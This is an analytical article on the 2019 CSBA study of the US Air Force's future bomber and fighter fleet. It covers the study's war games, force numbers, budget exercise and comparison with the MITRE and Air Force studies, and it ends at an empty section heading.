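# The 2019 CSBA study "An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition"

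## Why Congress ordered the study and what the Air Force was asking for

*An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition* (2019) examines which aircraft the US Air Force should own by 2030 and afterward. Mark Gunzinger, Carl Rehberg, Jacob Cohn, Timothy Walton and Lukas Autenried wrote it at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. Congress had ordered such studies in the fiscal 2018 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy. Gunzinger and colleagues recommend that the Air Force spend fifteen to twenty years building a somewhat larger and much stealthier fleet, with 383 bombers, including 288 new B-21s, and 2,107 fighters. That fleet should be able to defeat Chinese and Russian aggression at nearly the same time while still defending the United States and sustaining nuclear deterrence.

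The two lead authors, Gunzinger and Rehberg, were retired Air Force colonels and pilots who had done this kind of planning in government. Gunzinger had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense for forces and resources, and Rehberg had been chief of long-range plans at Air Force headquarters. Cohn worked on defense budgets, Walton on Chinese military doctrine, and Autenried on budgeting and long-term military competition. The study is dated March 29, 2019, and CSBA released it publicly on April 11.

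### Section 1064

Section 1064 of the act, which President Trump signed on December 12, 2017, required the secretary of defense to arrange three studies of alternative aircraft inventories through 2030. The Air Force would do one, consulting the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. The other two would go to a federally funded research and development center and an independent nonprofit institute, and the Pentagon chose MITRE and CSBA for these roles. The three teams had to work independently of one another and submit their reports by March 1, 2019, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex.

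The idea for the studies came from the Senate. Harrison (2019) compares the three studies in *The Air Force of the Future*, written for another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He recounts that the House bill had no similar provision and that negotiators from both chambers kept the Senate's. The Senate Armed Services Committee had complained that the Air Force lacked "an understandable and sufficient aircraft inventory force-sizing rationale", meaning that senators could not see how the service got from a strategy to a number of planes. They wanted "competing visions and alternatives". There was a precedent in fiscal 2016, for which Congress had ordered three studies of the Navy's future fleet and divided the work in the same way.

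Each team had to be aware of the aircraft the Air Force owned and planned to buy, but was free to depart from them. Congress listed nine matters to consider:

- the national security and defense strategies
- threats to US air and space forces through 2030
- the Air Force's traditional missions
- alternative missions
- the method for calculating aircraft numbers
- other analyses with different assumptions or scenarios
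- evolving technology, including uncrewed and space systems
- ways to lower operating and sustainment costs
- what the other armed services could contribute

The teams then had to recommend numbers of crewed and uncrewed aircraft by type, present any minority views, and use a "force-sizing construct" to connect strategy to aircraft. Gunzinger and colleagues call this a force planning construct, meaning the list of wars and missions a force must be large enough to handle, with the assumptions behind the list.

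It is less clear whether the teams could ignore budgets. The committee objected to letting "arbitrary budget restrictions" drive strategy. But Harrison points out that neither the committee's report nor the law directed anyone to ignore budgets, and operating costs were on the list. Gunzinger and colleagues based their advice for 2030 on the maturity of technology and the capacity of industry, and did not project how much money the Air Force would have. In their executive summary's one paragraph on operating costs, they suggest retiring old aircraft that are expensive to maintain and keeping a mix of crewed and uncrewed ones.

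### The goal of 386 squadrons

On September 17, 2018, half a year before the studies were due, Heather Wilson, then secretary of the Air Force, announced that the service had 312 operational squadrons and needed 386 by 2030. It had 401 at the end of the Cold War, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The Air Force We Need* (2018). Earlier that month, in the U.S. Air Force's *Operational squadrons key to "Air Force We Need"*, Wilson had explained that the service was counting operational squadrons because they are the ones that produce effects in battle.

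The Air Force had promised Congress a preliminary answer by the end of August. Its *The Air Force we need* describes the analysis as support for the service's larger Section 1064 study. The 386 figure and the Air Force's entry among the three studies therefore share an origin, and the two outside teams finished after that figure was already circulating. The Mitchell Institute's *Moving Toward the Air Force We Need* (2019) counts both outside studies as support for the goal.

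Air Force planners started from intelligence estimates of the threat in 2025–2030 and from the war plans of the military's combatant commanders. Seligman (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Seeks Largest Expansion Since Cold War*, quoted Wilson as saying that they had run about 2,000 variations in simulations and war games. By February 2019 General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's chief of staff, put the number of computer runs at about 3,000. In the Brookings Institution's *A Conversation with the Chief of Staff of the Air Force* (2019) he listed five missions that the force had to perform simultaneously:

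- defend the US homeland
- maintain the nuclear deterrent
- defeat a peer, meaning China or Russia
- deter a rogue state
- keep up the campaign against violent extremists

His interviewer asked whether this meant fighting China and Russia at the same time. Goldfein answered that it meant beating one peer while deterring a country such as North Korea, a lighter requirement than CSBA's two nearly simultaneous wars. He also said 386 squadrons would meet the objectives at "moderate" risk, a level he could define only in a classified setting, so outsiders cannot tell how far the total would fall if the Air Force accepted slightly more risk.

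The Military Officers Association of America broke down the 74 additional squadrons in *The Air Force Wants to Add 74 Operational Squadrons. Here's the Breakdown*.

| Squadron type | 2018 | Goal | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| Tanker | 40 | 54 | 14 |
| Combat search and rescue | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| Fighter | 55 | 62 | 7 |
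| Special operations | 20 | 27 | 7 |
| Space | 16 | 23 | 7 |
| Bomber | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Remotely piloted strike and reconnaissance | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| Airlift | 53 | 54 | 1 |
| Cyber | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Missile | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 312 | 386 | 74 |

Space, cyber and missile squadrons operate no aircraft. They make up 43 of the 312 squadrons and 50 of the 386, so the number of aircraft squadrons would grow from 269 to 336. Gunzinger and colleagues also count 269 aircraft squadrons in their executive summary, so 336 is the fair number to compare with a plan that covers only aircraft.

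The number of bomber squadrons and the number of command and reconnaissance squadrons would each grow by more than half, while the number of fighter squadrons would grow by only about an eighth. Goldfein said that a war with China or Russia would put long-range aircraft in heavy demand. He also defended the planned 386 squadrons as modest compared with the 401 of the 1991 Gulf War. The two forces differ considerably in makeup, however, since 134 of the 401 were fighter squadrons, compared with 62 of the 386.

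The day after Wilson's speech, Air Force leaders had not yet settled the cost of the new squadrons or the aircraft in each one, Defense Daily reported in *Cost, Breakdown of Proposed Additional Air Force Squadrons Yet to Be Determined* (2018). Wilson said the growth would take roughly 40,000 more airmen, and Seligman cites an estimate by Harrison that they would add $13 billion a year to operating costs.

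Senator Dan Sullivan thanked Wilson for the plan when he opened an October 2018 hearing, which the Senate Armed Services Committee published as *United States Air Force Readiness* (2021). He said that the average Air Force aircraft was 28 years old, and that the service had to balance keeping those aircraft ready for battle against adding squadrons.

### The fleet of 2019

Aircraft counts in these plans are comparable only when they use the same measure. Primary mission aircraft (PMAI in the study) are those assigned to a unit for its wartime mission. Total inventory (TAI) is all aircraft owned, including backups and replacements for losses. In 2019 the Air Force had 20 B-2 bombers in its total inventory, of which 16 were primary mission aircraft.

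The Air Force counts its forces in squadron equivalents, which vary in size by aircraft type. A fighter squadron equivalent was 21 primary mission aircraft, and a tanker squadron equivalent was 11 aircraft of total inventory. The seven extra fighter squadrons in the 386-squadron goal therefore come to about 147 primary mission fighters, and the fourteen extra tanker squadrons come to about 154 tankers.

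The authors sort aircraft by where they can survive. Penetrating aircraft, usually stealthy, can fly and fight inside defended airspace, as the B-2 can. Standoff aircraft fire from outside it, as the old B-52H would with cruise missiles. The Pentagon had no precise definitions of the airspace itself, so Gunzinger and colleagues wrote their own for three threat environments:

- **Permissive:** an enemy hardly hinders flying at all. US drones patrolled over Afghanistan in such conditions.
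- **Contested:** threats come from one direction, as they would for an aircraft approaching a coast with missile batteries at known sites.
- **Highly contested:** threats come continuously from several directions, many from mobile launchers that are hard to find, and jamming may cut communications. An aircraft over Lithuania in a war with Russia, with Russian air defenses in both Kaliningrad and Belarus, could face this.

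By these standards, little of the 2019 fleet could go where the study predicted the fighting would be. Of the 157 bombers, 75 were B-52Hs with an average age of 57 years, 62 were B-1Bs, and only the 20 B-2s were stealthy. The roughly 2,025 fighters included 935 F-16s, about 450 F-15s and 281 A-10 ground-attack planes, but only 186 F-22s and 171 F-35As, the two stealthy types. Stealth aircraft made up 17 percent of bombers and fighters together, and the study recommends 68 percent.

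The study's executive summary incorrectly puts non-stealthy types at about 97 percent of primary mission fighters. The study's own table gives 974 out of 1,145, or 85 percent. That is still a large majority, so the study's argument holds. The total of 1,145 was exactly the minimum that Congress had set in law. By September 2026 the Air Force had fallen to 1,098, according to Military Times' *Congress may alter Air Force fighter structure* (2026).

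The 252 MQ-9 Reapers, remotely flown drones for surveillance and light strikes, averaged only about five years old. The Air Force had bought them mainly for counterterrorism and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the study rates them fit only for permissive airspace. Adding drones also made some of the shrinkage elsewhere less obvious. Between 2001 and 2019 the Air Force lost 550 fighters, 152 tankers and 51 bombers, while its command and reconnaissance fleet, which includes the drones, grew by 307.

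The study treats range as no less a concern than stealth. It calculates that aircraft with an unrefueled combat radius under 1,000 nautical miles provided 79 percent of the Air Force's potential daily strike capacity, assuming two sorties a day for each of these aircraft and 0.8 for each longer-range one. Flying two sorties a day requires working airbases fairly near the enemy, and the study predicts that China and Russia would attack those bases with missiles.

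### The planning that the authors blame

Gunzinger and colleagues trace this fleet to the 1990s, when the Pentagon prepared to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, each closely resembling the 1991 campaign against Iraq. Planners assumed US forces would have months to build up and could deploy unopposed to bases near the enemy. They expected few attacks on those bases, quick control of the air, safe refueling close to the fighting and secure communications. They also counted on moving some planes from one war to the other, which lowered the number of aircraft they needed.

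Under such assumptions a few stealth aircraft would be enough, because they would strike first and the rest of the force would follow once enemy defenses were down. According to the study, this reasoning led the Pentagon in 1997 to end B-2 production at 21 aircraft instead of 132. The Pentagon later stopped F-22 production at 187, against an original requirement that the study gives as 750 in one place and 381 in another. The authors grant that the assumptions were reasonable in the 1990s, but they criticize the Pentagon for continuing to use them while China and Russia built dense air defenses and missiles that could reach American bases.

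"An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition" acknowledges that funding also contributed to this. Air Force procurement funding fell by 47 percent after the Cold War, about twice the drop after Vietnam. Smaller orders raised the cost of each aircraft, which encouraged further cuts. When budgets recovered after 2001, much of the increase went to operations, personnel, upgrades, transport planes and drones.

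Harrison puts more weight on operating costs. The Air Force requested $205 billion for fiscal 2020, close to its 1985 peak of $210 billion adjusted for inflation, but the money would support about 5,300 aircraft, compared with more than 9,400 in 1985. Gunzinger and colleagues attribute part of the rise in cost per aircraft to age. Harrison doubts this, citing a Congressional Budget Office analysis of nine aircraft types that found almost no correlation (0.14) between an aircraft's age and the yearly growth in its cost per flying hour. The analysis looked at how fast costs grow rather than how high they are, so retiring a particular old type could still save money. But the result weakens the case that a newer fleet would be cheaper to run, and CSBA was proposing a fleet that was both newer and larger.

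## War games as evidence for a larger bomber force

The figure of 288 B-21s comes from war games. Gunzinger and colleagues had experts plan air campaigns against China and Russia, recorded which aircraft the experts wanted, and added up the requests.

"An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition" began with three classified workshops, where strategists, defense planners, aircraft designers and people with operational experience examined new ways of carrying out the Air Force's main missions. Each workshop ended in a small war game. Then, in a week-long classified war game, teams commanding the future forces of China and Russia played against teams of American planners and operators. Players from the Navy, Marine Corps and Army also took part. The week ended with a separate budget exercise in which teams had to pay for their choices. The games were set in 2035 so that players could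 use aircraft that did not yet exist.

### Two wars, weeks apart

In the European scenario, Russia invades Lithuania to open a land corridor between Belarus and Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, and to cut the Baltic states off from the rest of NATO. In the Pacific scenario, China takes advantage of the war in Europe to seize parts of the South China Sea. The United States gets up to five days' clear warning of the Russian attack and up to seven days' clear warning of the Chinese attack. The Pacific war starts ten to twenty days after the European one according to the main text, but five to ten days after it according to two of the notes.

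Several assumptions raised the number of aircraft these wars would require. Almost no aircraft could move from one war to the other. The study did not reduce the Air Force's share to account for forces from allies or the other armed services, although it acknowledges that some, such as Army artillery, could help suppress Russian air defenses. It left out such help because it was uncertain when the capabilities would exist and whether allies would provide them. Missile attacks would allow only a few flights at first from airbases in Eastern Europe, Scandinavia and the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines. Tankers and radar planes would have to stay about 500 nautical miles from Kaliningrad and 800 from China's coast.

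"An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition" also assumes that there would be enough munitions, even though it concludes that the Pentagon's real stocks fall well short. The number of aircraft therefore became the main limit on what a team could strike. In a real war, a larger bomber fleet might run out of munitions.

The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy and the Air Force's 386-squadron plan both asked for less than the CSBA study does. They called for a force that could defeat one major power while deterring a second aggressor. *An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition* argues that a small holding force would not deter the second country, because China and Russia would fight close to home and could take what they wanted before American reinforcements arrived. Driving them out afterward would be much harder. This is a good reason to keep substantial forces for a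 second war, but it does not settle how large they must be, and the study does not report testing a smaller force.

The restriction on moving aircraft between wars is hardest to defend for bombers, which can reach either war from distant bases. The Pentagon's 1997 defense review expected bombers to switch between wars. Gunzinger and colleagues answer that a war with a major power would last far longer than planners expected in the 1990s, so the bombers would still be needed in the first war. Yet their European team aimed to halt the Russian advance within seven days. If it succeeded and China waited twenty days, some bombers might be free, although the team also wanted to keep up continuous strikes. Bombers would be very unlikely to be free if China waited only five days.

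### How the requests became 288 bombers

Each team could request as many aircraft of a type as could feasibly be in service between 2035 and 2040. The study increased the requests on the assumption that 80 percent of aircraft would be fit to fly at any time. It then added aircraft held back for nuclear deterrence and homeland defense, and used Air Force ratios to convert primary mission aircraft into total inventory.

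The B-21 force consists of 86 aircraft for Europe, 106 for the Pacific and 14 held back for nuclear deterrence. That makes 206 primary mission aircraft, or 288 in total inventory. The nuclear figure, about one squadron, is illustrative because the real requirement is secret.

In the table below, every column except the last counts primary mission aircraft.

| Aircraft | Europe | Pacific | Held back | Total demand | Recommended | Total inventory |
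|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-21 | 86 | 106 | 14 | 206 | 206 | 288 |
| B-2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| B-52H | 30 | 52 | 14 | 96 | 44 | 75 |
| Penetrating counter-air | 115 | 85 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 282 |
| F-35A | 265 | 321 | 0 | 586 | 586 | 908 |
| F-22A | 137 | 30 | 0 | 167 | 137 | 186 |
| F-15E | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 159 |
| F-16 | 40 | 120 | 146 | 306 | 306 | 572 |

"An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition" does not calculate a force for a single war, but one can be derived from its figures. Without the European war, the B-21 requirement falls to 120 primary mission aircraft, or about 168 in total inventory at the same ratio. Without the Pacific war, it falls to 100, or about 140 in total. Planning for both wars rather than the Pacific war alone therefore accounts for about 120 of the 288 bombers.

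Both single-war figures are well above the 100 B-21s that the Air Force planned to own. An inventory of 100 would provide about 72 primary mission aircraft. Holding back 14 for nuclear deterrence would leave 58, little more than half of what the Pacific team requested. The case for more than 100 B-21s therefore holds even without the second war, provided the teams' requests were reasonable.

There are two reasons to treat those requests cautiously. The secretary of defense had set an 80 percent readiness target for fighters, and CSBA applied it to bombers too. Without that adjustment, the teams wanted about 154 B-21s ready to fly. If only 60 percent were ready, the two wars would take 256 primary mission B-21s instead of 192. The ceiling on requests also makes the result hard to interpret, because teams that reached it might have wanted more, but they paid nothing for their aircraft and so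 had little reason to ask for fewer.

The teams' wartime demand and the nuclear reserve came to 96 B-52H primary mission aircraft. The Air Force had 44 and could not build more, so "An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition" recommended 44. It did much the same with the F-22A, whose production had also ended. The recommended force could not fully carry out the plans used to size it, and its largest bomber shortage would be in standoff aircraft. The study still recommended retiring the B-1B, which can carry 24 standoff missiles, as B-21s arrived.

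### Flying in or firing from a distance

Both teams used stealth bombers for much more than their traditional job of hitting fixed sites. B-21s also attacked mobile air defenses, and in Europe they struck invading troops and supported friendly soldiers from the first day. CSBA gave the teams lists of more than 29,000 aimpoints for Russia and about 50,000 for China. An aimpoint is a spot for a weapon to hit, and one target may have several.

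Many of the most dangerous targets, such as missile launchers and air-defense batteries, can move, so an attacker may have to strike them within a few minutes or even seconds of finding them. The study estimates that a missile flying at six times the speed of sound takes about ten minutes to travel 600 nautical miles. Operators could send it a new location on the way, but the enemy might jam the link. A bomber already nearby can find the target with its own sensors and attack with a weapon that has a short flight time.

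Gunzinger and colleagues also argue that long-range weapons cost more than shorter-range ones, because they are larger and often need expensive sensors or communications equipment. Their size also means an aircraft can carry fewer of them. Over tens of thousands of aimpoints, the difference in cost becomes enormous. Bombers can also fly from northern Australia, Diego Garcia or the United States, where they are safer from Chinese missiles than aircraft on the First Island Chain. They make fewer flights because of the distance, but their large payloads partly make up for it.

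The argument from flight time applies mainly to mobile or relocatable weapons, which account for 6,500 of the roughly 50,000 aimpoints on the Chinese target list, or 13 percent. They matter disproportionately because they include weapons that threaten American aircraft and bases. A ten-minute flight is much less of a drawback against fixed targets. About 70 percent of all the aimpoints lie within 250 nautical miles of the coast, where standoff missiles can reach them most easily.

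The cost comparison includes the price of weapons but not of the aircraft that must carry them into defended airspace. The study recommends that planners compare costs across a whole campaign, but its chapter on strike gives no such totals.

The number of bombers needed also depends on how many would survive. The study's description of the B-21 is notional, and its chapters on the air campaigns report plans and requests but no losses. If even 2 percent of bombers failed to return from each mission, a fleet would lose about 45 percent of its aircraft over thirty missions. At the 0.8 flights a day that the study assumes for long-range aircraft, that would take just over five weeks. The study bases the number of spare aircraft in the total inventory on standard Air Force ratios, not on results in the games.

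A president might also forbid some of the attacks. The Pacific team planned to strike anti-satellite sites deep inside China, a nuclear power, within three days. "An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition" describes a large missile attack on the United States as highly escalatory, and Chinese leaders could see strikes on their own territory the same way. A ban on deep strikes would weaken the case for so many penetrating bombers.

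The dispute is over the proportion of standoff to penetrating aircraft. None of these objections would justify relying on standoff weapons alone, and the study does not propose relying only on penetrating aircraft. Its teams used B-52Hs and F-15Es to launch missiles at fixed sites and to provoke enemy radars into revealing themselves. The study reports no game in which a mainly standoff force fought the same two wars, which would have been the most direct test.

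### Fighters and the path to 2030

The bombers would need escorts, so "An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition" proposes 200 primary mission penetrating counter-air aircraft, or 282 in total inventory. These aircraft would fight enemy planes and attack and jam air-defense radars. Each might have an unrefueled combat radius of 1,500 nautical miles or more, compared with about 700 for the F-35A and 500 for the F-22A. The European team considered a separate jamming aircraft but decided to spread the work among all its penetrating aircraft and weapons.

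"An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition" advises against buying the F-15X, a new version of an old non-stealthy fighter, because it could not operate in contested airspace and would take money from aircraft that could. It proposes using F-16s to defend airbases and the United States, which would free stealthy fighters for harder missions.

"An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition" recommends an inventory for 2030 as an intermediate step toward this force. It has 55 B-21s instead of the 38 expected under existing plans, and the first 50 penetrating counter-air aircraft. It also has 911 F-35As instead of 762, which would mean buying at least 70 a year, up from about 50. Since the final force has 908 F-35As, that purchase would essentially be complete by 2030. Most of the remaining work would be building another 233 B-21s and 232 penetrating counter-air aircraft. At 20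 B-21s a year, the highest rate the study assumes for the late 2020s, the B-21 fleet would not reach 288 until about 2042, later than the study's own schedule of fifteen to twenty years from 2019.

CSBA's plan would raise the stealth share of bombers and fighters from 17 to 68 percent of the total inventory, and from 15 to 72 percent of primary mission aircraft. Much of that increase was already planned. The study's projection of existing Air Force plans implies a stealth share of about 46 percent by 2030, mainly because F-35As would replace older fighters. CSBA's plan mainly added range, through the B-21 and the new fighter.

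### How much weight the games can bear

War games like these are better for identifying the types of aircraft the Air Force lacks than for determining how many it needs. The two teams faced different enemies in very different regions, yet both chose stealthy, long-range aircraft for the hardest missions. Both also set aside F-16s and drones to defend airbases, after concluding that the Air Force could not count on another service to do it. Their agreement is some evidence for changing the mix of aircraft, but both teams assumed damaged bases and distant tankers, which already favored long-range aircraft.

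The exact totals deserve less confidence because the study gives one set of requests for each war, so readers cannot see how much the numbers would change with different players. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the games. In the thousands of computer runs behind the Air Force's 386-squadron goal, analysts could at least vary one assumption at a time, though outsiders cannot check those runs either.

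### Bomber and fighter plans in 2026

Under the CSBA study's schedule, the Air Force should have had 162 bombers in 2025, including the first five B-21s. Gunzinger and Penney's *The Force We Need* reports that it had 141 in September 2025, and that only 19 of them, all B-2s, could make long-range penetrating strikes. The paper also puts the stealthy share of the Air Force's 2,000 fighters at 20 percent. That is probably too low, because F-35A deliveries at the 2018 rate of 44 a year would have raised the share to about 30 percent.

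In February 2026 the Air Force intended to buy at least 100 B-21s and 185 F-47s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Needs 200 B-21s, 300 F-47s to Deny Enemy ‘Sanctuaries’*. The F-47 is a new stealth fighter with a similar role to the study's penetrating counter-air aircraft. At the 2019 ratio, 185 F-47s would provide about 131 primary mission aircraft, enough to meet either team's request for the penetrating counter-air aircraft but not both together. The B-21 plan would not meet either team's request for bombers.

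By 2026, Gunzinger was at the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, a group that supports the Air Force. *Strategic Attack* (Gunzinger and Penney 2026) recommends 300 F-47s and at least 200 B-21s, enough to attack the bases deep inside China from which it could launch missiles and planes during an invasion of Taiwan. Heather Penney called the planned fleet "a raid force, not a campaign force", able to carry out a single operation like the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites but not to keep up the pressure for long.

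The new bomber figure is 88 below the 2019 recommendation and much closer to the 168 that the earlier numbers imply for a Pacific war alone. Penney told reporters that the figure was not based on a world war but included bombers for a nuclear reserve and to cover losses in a long conflict. Gunzinger and Penney write that multiple studies have recommended at least 200 B-21s. The 2019 study also did so, so this support is not entirely independent of Gunzinger's own work.

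The additional 100 B-21s and 115 F-47s would cost more than $100 billion, according to rough estimates in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Penney countered that standoff weapons are expensive too, since each shot from the Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile costs upwards of $40 million. At that price, $100 billion would buy at most 2,500 missiles, far too few for the 50,000 aimpoints in the 2019 game. But Dark Eagle is particularly expensive, and the 2019 study describes the JASSM, an existing air-launched cruise missile, as relatively affordable. Because larger fleets could take a decade or more to build, Gunzinger and Penney want the Air Force to keep all its B-2s and buy more F-35s in the meantime.

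## The budget exercise, the rival studies and the reception

Gunzinger and colleagues recommend 383 bombers and 2,107 fighters but give no total price for them. They conclude only that trying to finish the whole force by 2030 would be "costly, likely prohibitively so".

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a penetrating counter-air aircraft could cost about $300 million in 2018 dollars, according to Air Force Times' *Budget watchdogs warn of expensive price tag for next Air Force fighter* (2018). At that price, the 282 in the plan would cost about $85 billion, including $15 billion for the first 50, due by 2030. The 149 F-35As that CSBA would add to existing plans by then would cost another $12 billion to $13 billion, based on the study's price of $80 million to $89 million each. These sums leave out development, bombers, tankers and the cost of flying the aircraft.

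### Four teams on fixed budgets

CSBA's main war game in 2018 closed with a budget exercise, the Strategic Choices Exercise, in which players had to pay for the aircraft they wanted. Four teams of planners, technologists and people with operational experience started from the Air Force's planned forces and programs. They added and cut items listed in a CSBA database over two five-year turns, covering fiscal 2020 to 2029. One team had the projected budget and had to match every new purchase with an equal cut. The other three had budgets that were $4 billion a year lower, $4 billion a year higher and $8 billion a year higher.

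Every team ended up with a smaller fleet than the Air Force had planned. The table shows changes from a planned 2030 total inventory of 3,769 aircraft. The older fighters are A-10s, F-15s and F-16s that the teams retired early.

| Ten-year budget | B-21s | F-35As | Penetrating counter-air | Older fighters | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion a year less | +17 | 0 | +30 | −712 | −944 |
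| As projected | +15 | +70 | +30 | −491 | −673 |
| $4 billion a year more | +12 | +90 | +30 | −575 | −554 |
| $8 billion a year more | +17 | +40 | +60 | −412 | −507 |
| CSBA's advice for 2030 | +17 | +149 | +50 | 0 | +246 |

Gunzinger and colleagues give the last figure as an increase of 366, but the entries in their column add up to 246. Their separate summary of the 2030 inventory implies 256, because it counts the retirement of 20 B-1Bs as already planned and includes 40 rather than 50 of the MQ-X, a proposed stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft. On either count, CSBA recommended at least 750 more aircraft for 2030 than any of its own teams chose.

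Most of that gap comes from retirements. The teams sped up the B-21 and the new fighter about as much as CSBA recommends, but they paid for this by retiring old aircraft early, while CSBA would leave the old fighters on their existing schedule. CSBA also recommends adding more F-35As than any team bought. The poorest team bought no extra F-35As, which the authors attribute to its budget.

Harrison noticed the contrast and suggests two reasons for it. The players may have judged that the fleet needed rebalancing more than growth, and some of what they paid for would not have reached squadrons by 2030. A fleet can therefore shrink in the 2020s and grow later, and CSBA wanted fifteen to twenty years to build its full force, so the exercise does not show that 288 B-21s are unaffordable. It still undercuts the advice for 2030, because experienced planners did not keep the fleet at its planned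 size even with an extra $80 billion over ten years.

Each budget had only one team, so the effect of money is hard to separate from the players' preferences. For example, the team with $4 billion more a year bought 90 extra F-35As, while the team with $8 billion more bought 40. The budget differences were also small compared with the sums the teams moved around, which averaged $194 billion. The team on the projected budget moved the most, about $216 billion.

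The teams also had to divide their money between aircraft and munitions, which the war games had assumed to be plentiful. They bought few long-range hypersonic missiles, again because of their cost, size and flight time. All four teams paid to harden airbases and prepare extra airfields. The two without additional money concluded that the Air Force could not both start changing its fleet and take on more of the defense of its bases. The two with additional money bought ground-based defenses, including high-energy lasers. Three teams closed bases in the United States.

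### The cost of keeping aircraft

CSBA published operating costs only as ratios, because the dollar figures were for official use. With the A-10's hourly cost in fiscal 2017 set at 1.0, the F-16's was 1.06, the F-35A's 2.6, the F-22's 3.4 and the MQ-9 Reaper's 0.25. An F-35A therefore costs almost two and a half times as much per hour to fly as the F-16 it replaces. Gunzinger and colleagues use these ratios to argue for keeping some cheap aircraft for permissive airspace, so that the stealth fighters can prepare for harder wars.

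Hourly figures can mislead, however. MITRE points out that a fleet's fixed costs, such as its training and maintenance networks, are usually far larger than the costs that vary with flying, so the cost per aircraft rises steeply in fleets of fewer than about 150. Analysts at Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21, first noticed this pattern, and MITRE confirmed it with Air Force data.

Harrison fits a formula to the same relationship, in which a fleet's yearly cost is $160 million multiplied by the square root of the number of aircraft. By this formula, 100 B-21s would cost $1.6 billion a year and 288 would cost about $2.7 billion, so nearly tripling the fleet would raise its cost by only 70 percent. Twenty B-2s would cost about $36 million each a year, compared with $9 million for each of the 288 B-21s. The formula treats all aircraft types alike, so it is a poor guide to what a stealth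 bomber will cost. Still, the pattern favors CSBA's large B-21 fleet and counts against the advice to keep 20 B-2s until about 2040.

CSBA sized its force on the assumption that 80 percent of aircraft would be fit to fly, but MITRE gives 2017 rates of 53 percent for the B-1, 54 percent for the B-2 and 72 percent for the B-52. MITRE estimates that raising every type to 80 percent would cost $27.3 billion through 2030. Without that spending, the Air Force would need even more aircraft than CSBA recommends to carry out the same campaigns.

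### Three studies of different wars

MITRE concentrated on a war in the Indo-Pacific and built a computer model of where aircraft could be based, given the missile threat, base defenses, payloads and missions. In the model, bombers needed no more than 20 percent of the fuel that tankers could deliver, while fighters needed 60 to 70 percent. Because MITRE used a different method from CSBA's, this result is useful independent support for buying more long-range aircraft. MITRE also recommended four more rear bases, each able to take up to 24 bombers and 18 tankers.

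The Air Force published only six pages. According to Harrison, its analysts assumed that existing programs would deliver as planned and did not consider new technology. They gave numbers of squadrons instead of aircraft, so Harrison estimated the number of aircraft from rough averages per squadron. The table below uses his figures for 2030, except for the cost figures, which come from MITRE.

| | MITRE | CSBA | Air Force |
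|---|---|---|---|
| Main wars | China | China and Russia, nearly at once | Defeat one major power, deter another |
| Bombers | 195 | 192 | 238 |
| B-21s among them | 38 | 55 | Not given |
| Fighters | 2,633 | 2,198 | 2,294 |
| Tankers | 520 | 520 | 594 |
| Uncrewed strike and reconnaissance | 252 | 292 | 270 |
| Added cost through 2030 | $60.6 billion | Not given | Not given |

The fighter figures are the least reliable. Harrison calculated a total of 2,633 for MITRE's fleet by adding the 400 light fighters MITRE wanted for homeland defense to the fleet already planned. His total is probably too high, because MITRE writes that its numbers of fighters, bombers, tankers and trainers are nearly identical to those in the Air Force's plan, and that older fighters would retire sooner. Harrison's count of the planned fleet also includes 234 new F-15EXs that CSBA's projection leaves out, so CSBA's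 2,198 fighters are a cut of 35 in his comparison and an increase of 199 in CSBA's own.

MITRE's $60.6 billion would add about 10 percent to what the Air Force planned to spend on aircraft through 2030. That is roughly $5 billion a year, between the increases CSBA gave its two richer teams. About half would go to acquisition and most of the rest to readiness.

The F-15 is the aircraft the studies disagree about most sharply. MITRE wanted 24 new ones a year, while CSBA advised against buying any. MITRE reasoned that pilots can endure only about ten hours on a combat mission in any fighter, so the fighter that carries more weapons delivers more combat power. But MITRE did not examine how well each type fights or survives, so its analysis cannot rebut CSBA's objection that the F-15 could not operate in contested airspace.

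The F-15 has a cost advantage, though. *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2020*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the F-15EX at only about 10 percent less than an F-35 to buy but a projected 40 percent less to sustain. The value of that saving depends on how much the fighters would operate outside enemy air defenses.

### Similar totals, different squadrons

CSBA's study became public early, when it appeared briefly on a Defense Department website in March 2019. Defense News obtained a copy, and its reporter Valerie Insinna compared CSBA's final force with the Air Force's goal of 386 squadrons in a story that Air Force Times also carried. She suggested that 386 might not be enough. Her comparison covered only the types of aircraft for which CSBA gave squadron numbers.

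| Squadrons | Existing | Air Force goal | CSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 9 | 14 | 24 |
| Fighter | 55 | 62 | 65 |
| Tanker | 40 | 54 | 58 |
| Uncrewed strike and reconnaissance | 25 | 27 | 43 |
| Command and reconnaissance | 40 | 62 | 33 |
| Total | 169 | 219 | 223 |

The totals of 219 and 223 are surprisingly close, given that CSBA was planning for two major wars and the Air Force for one. But a squadron equivalent of drones has about six primary mission aircraft, compared with 21 for fighters, so the totals are a poor measure of fighting power. CSBA wanted ten more bomber squadrons than the Air Force did and 29 fewer for command and reconnaissance, where it expected stealthy drones and a network of sensors to replace large radar planes. Advocates who cite the study in support of the 386-squadron goal are right that it called for growth, but CSBA wanted a different mix of squadrons.

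CSBA's bombers would also arrive later. Its force for 2030 has the fewest bombers of the three, because 20 B-1Bs would retire while B-21s were still entering service. MITRE would have kept every bomber until at least 50 B-21s were operational, in the mid-2030s.

### Harrison's criticism and the authors' case

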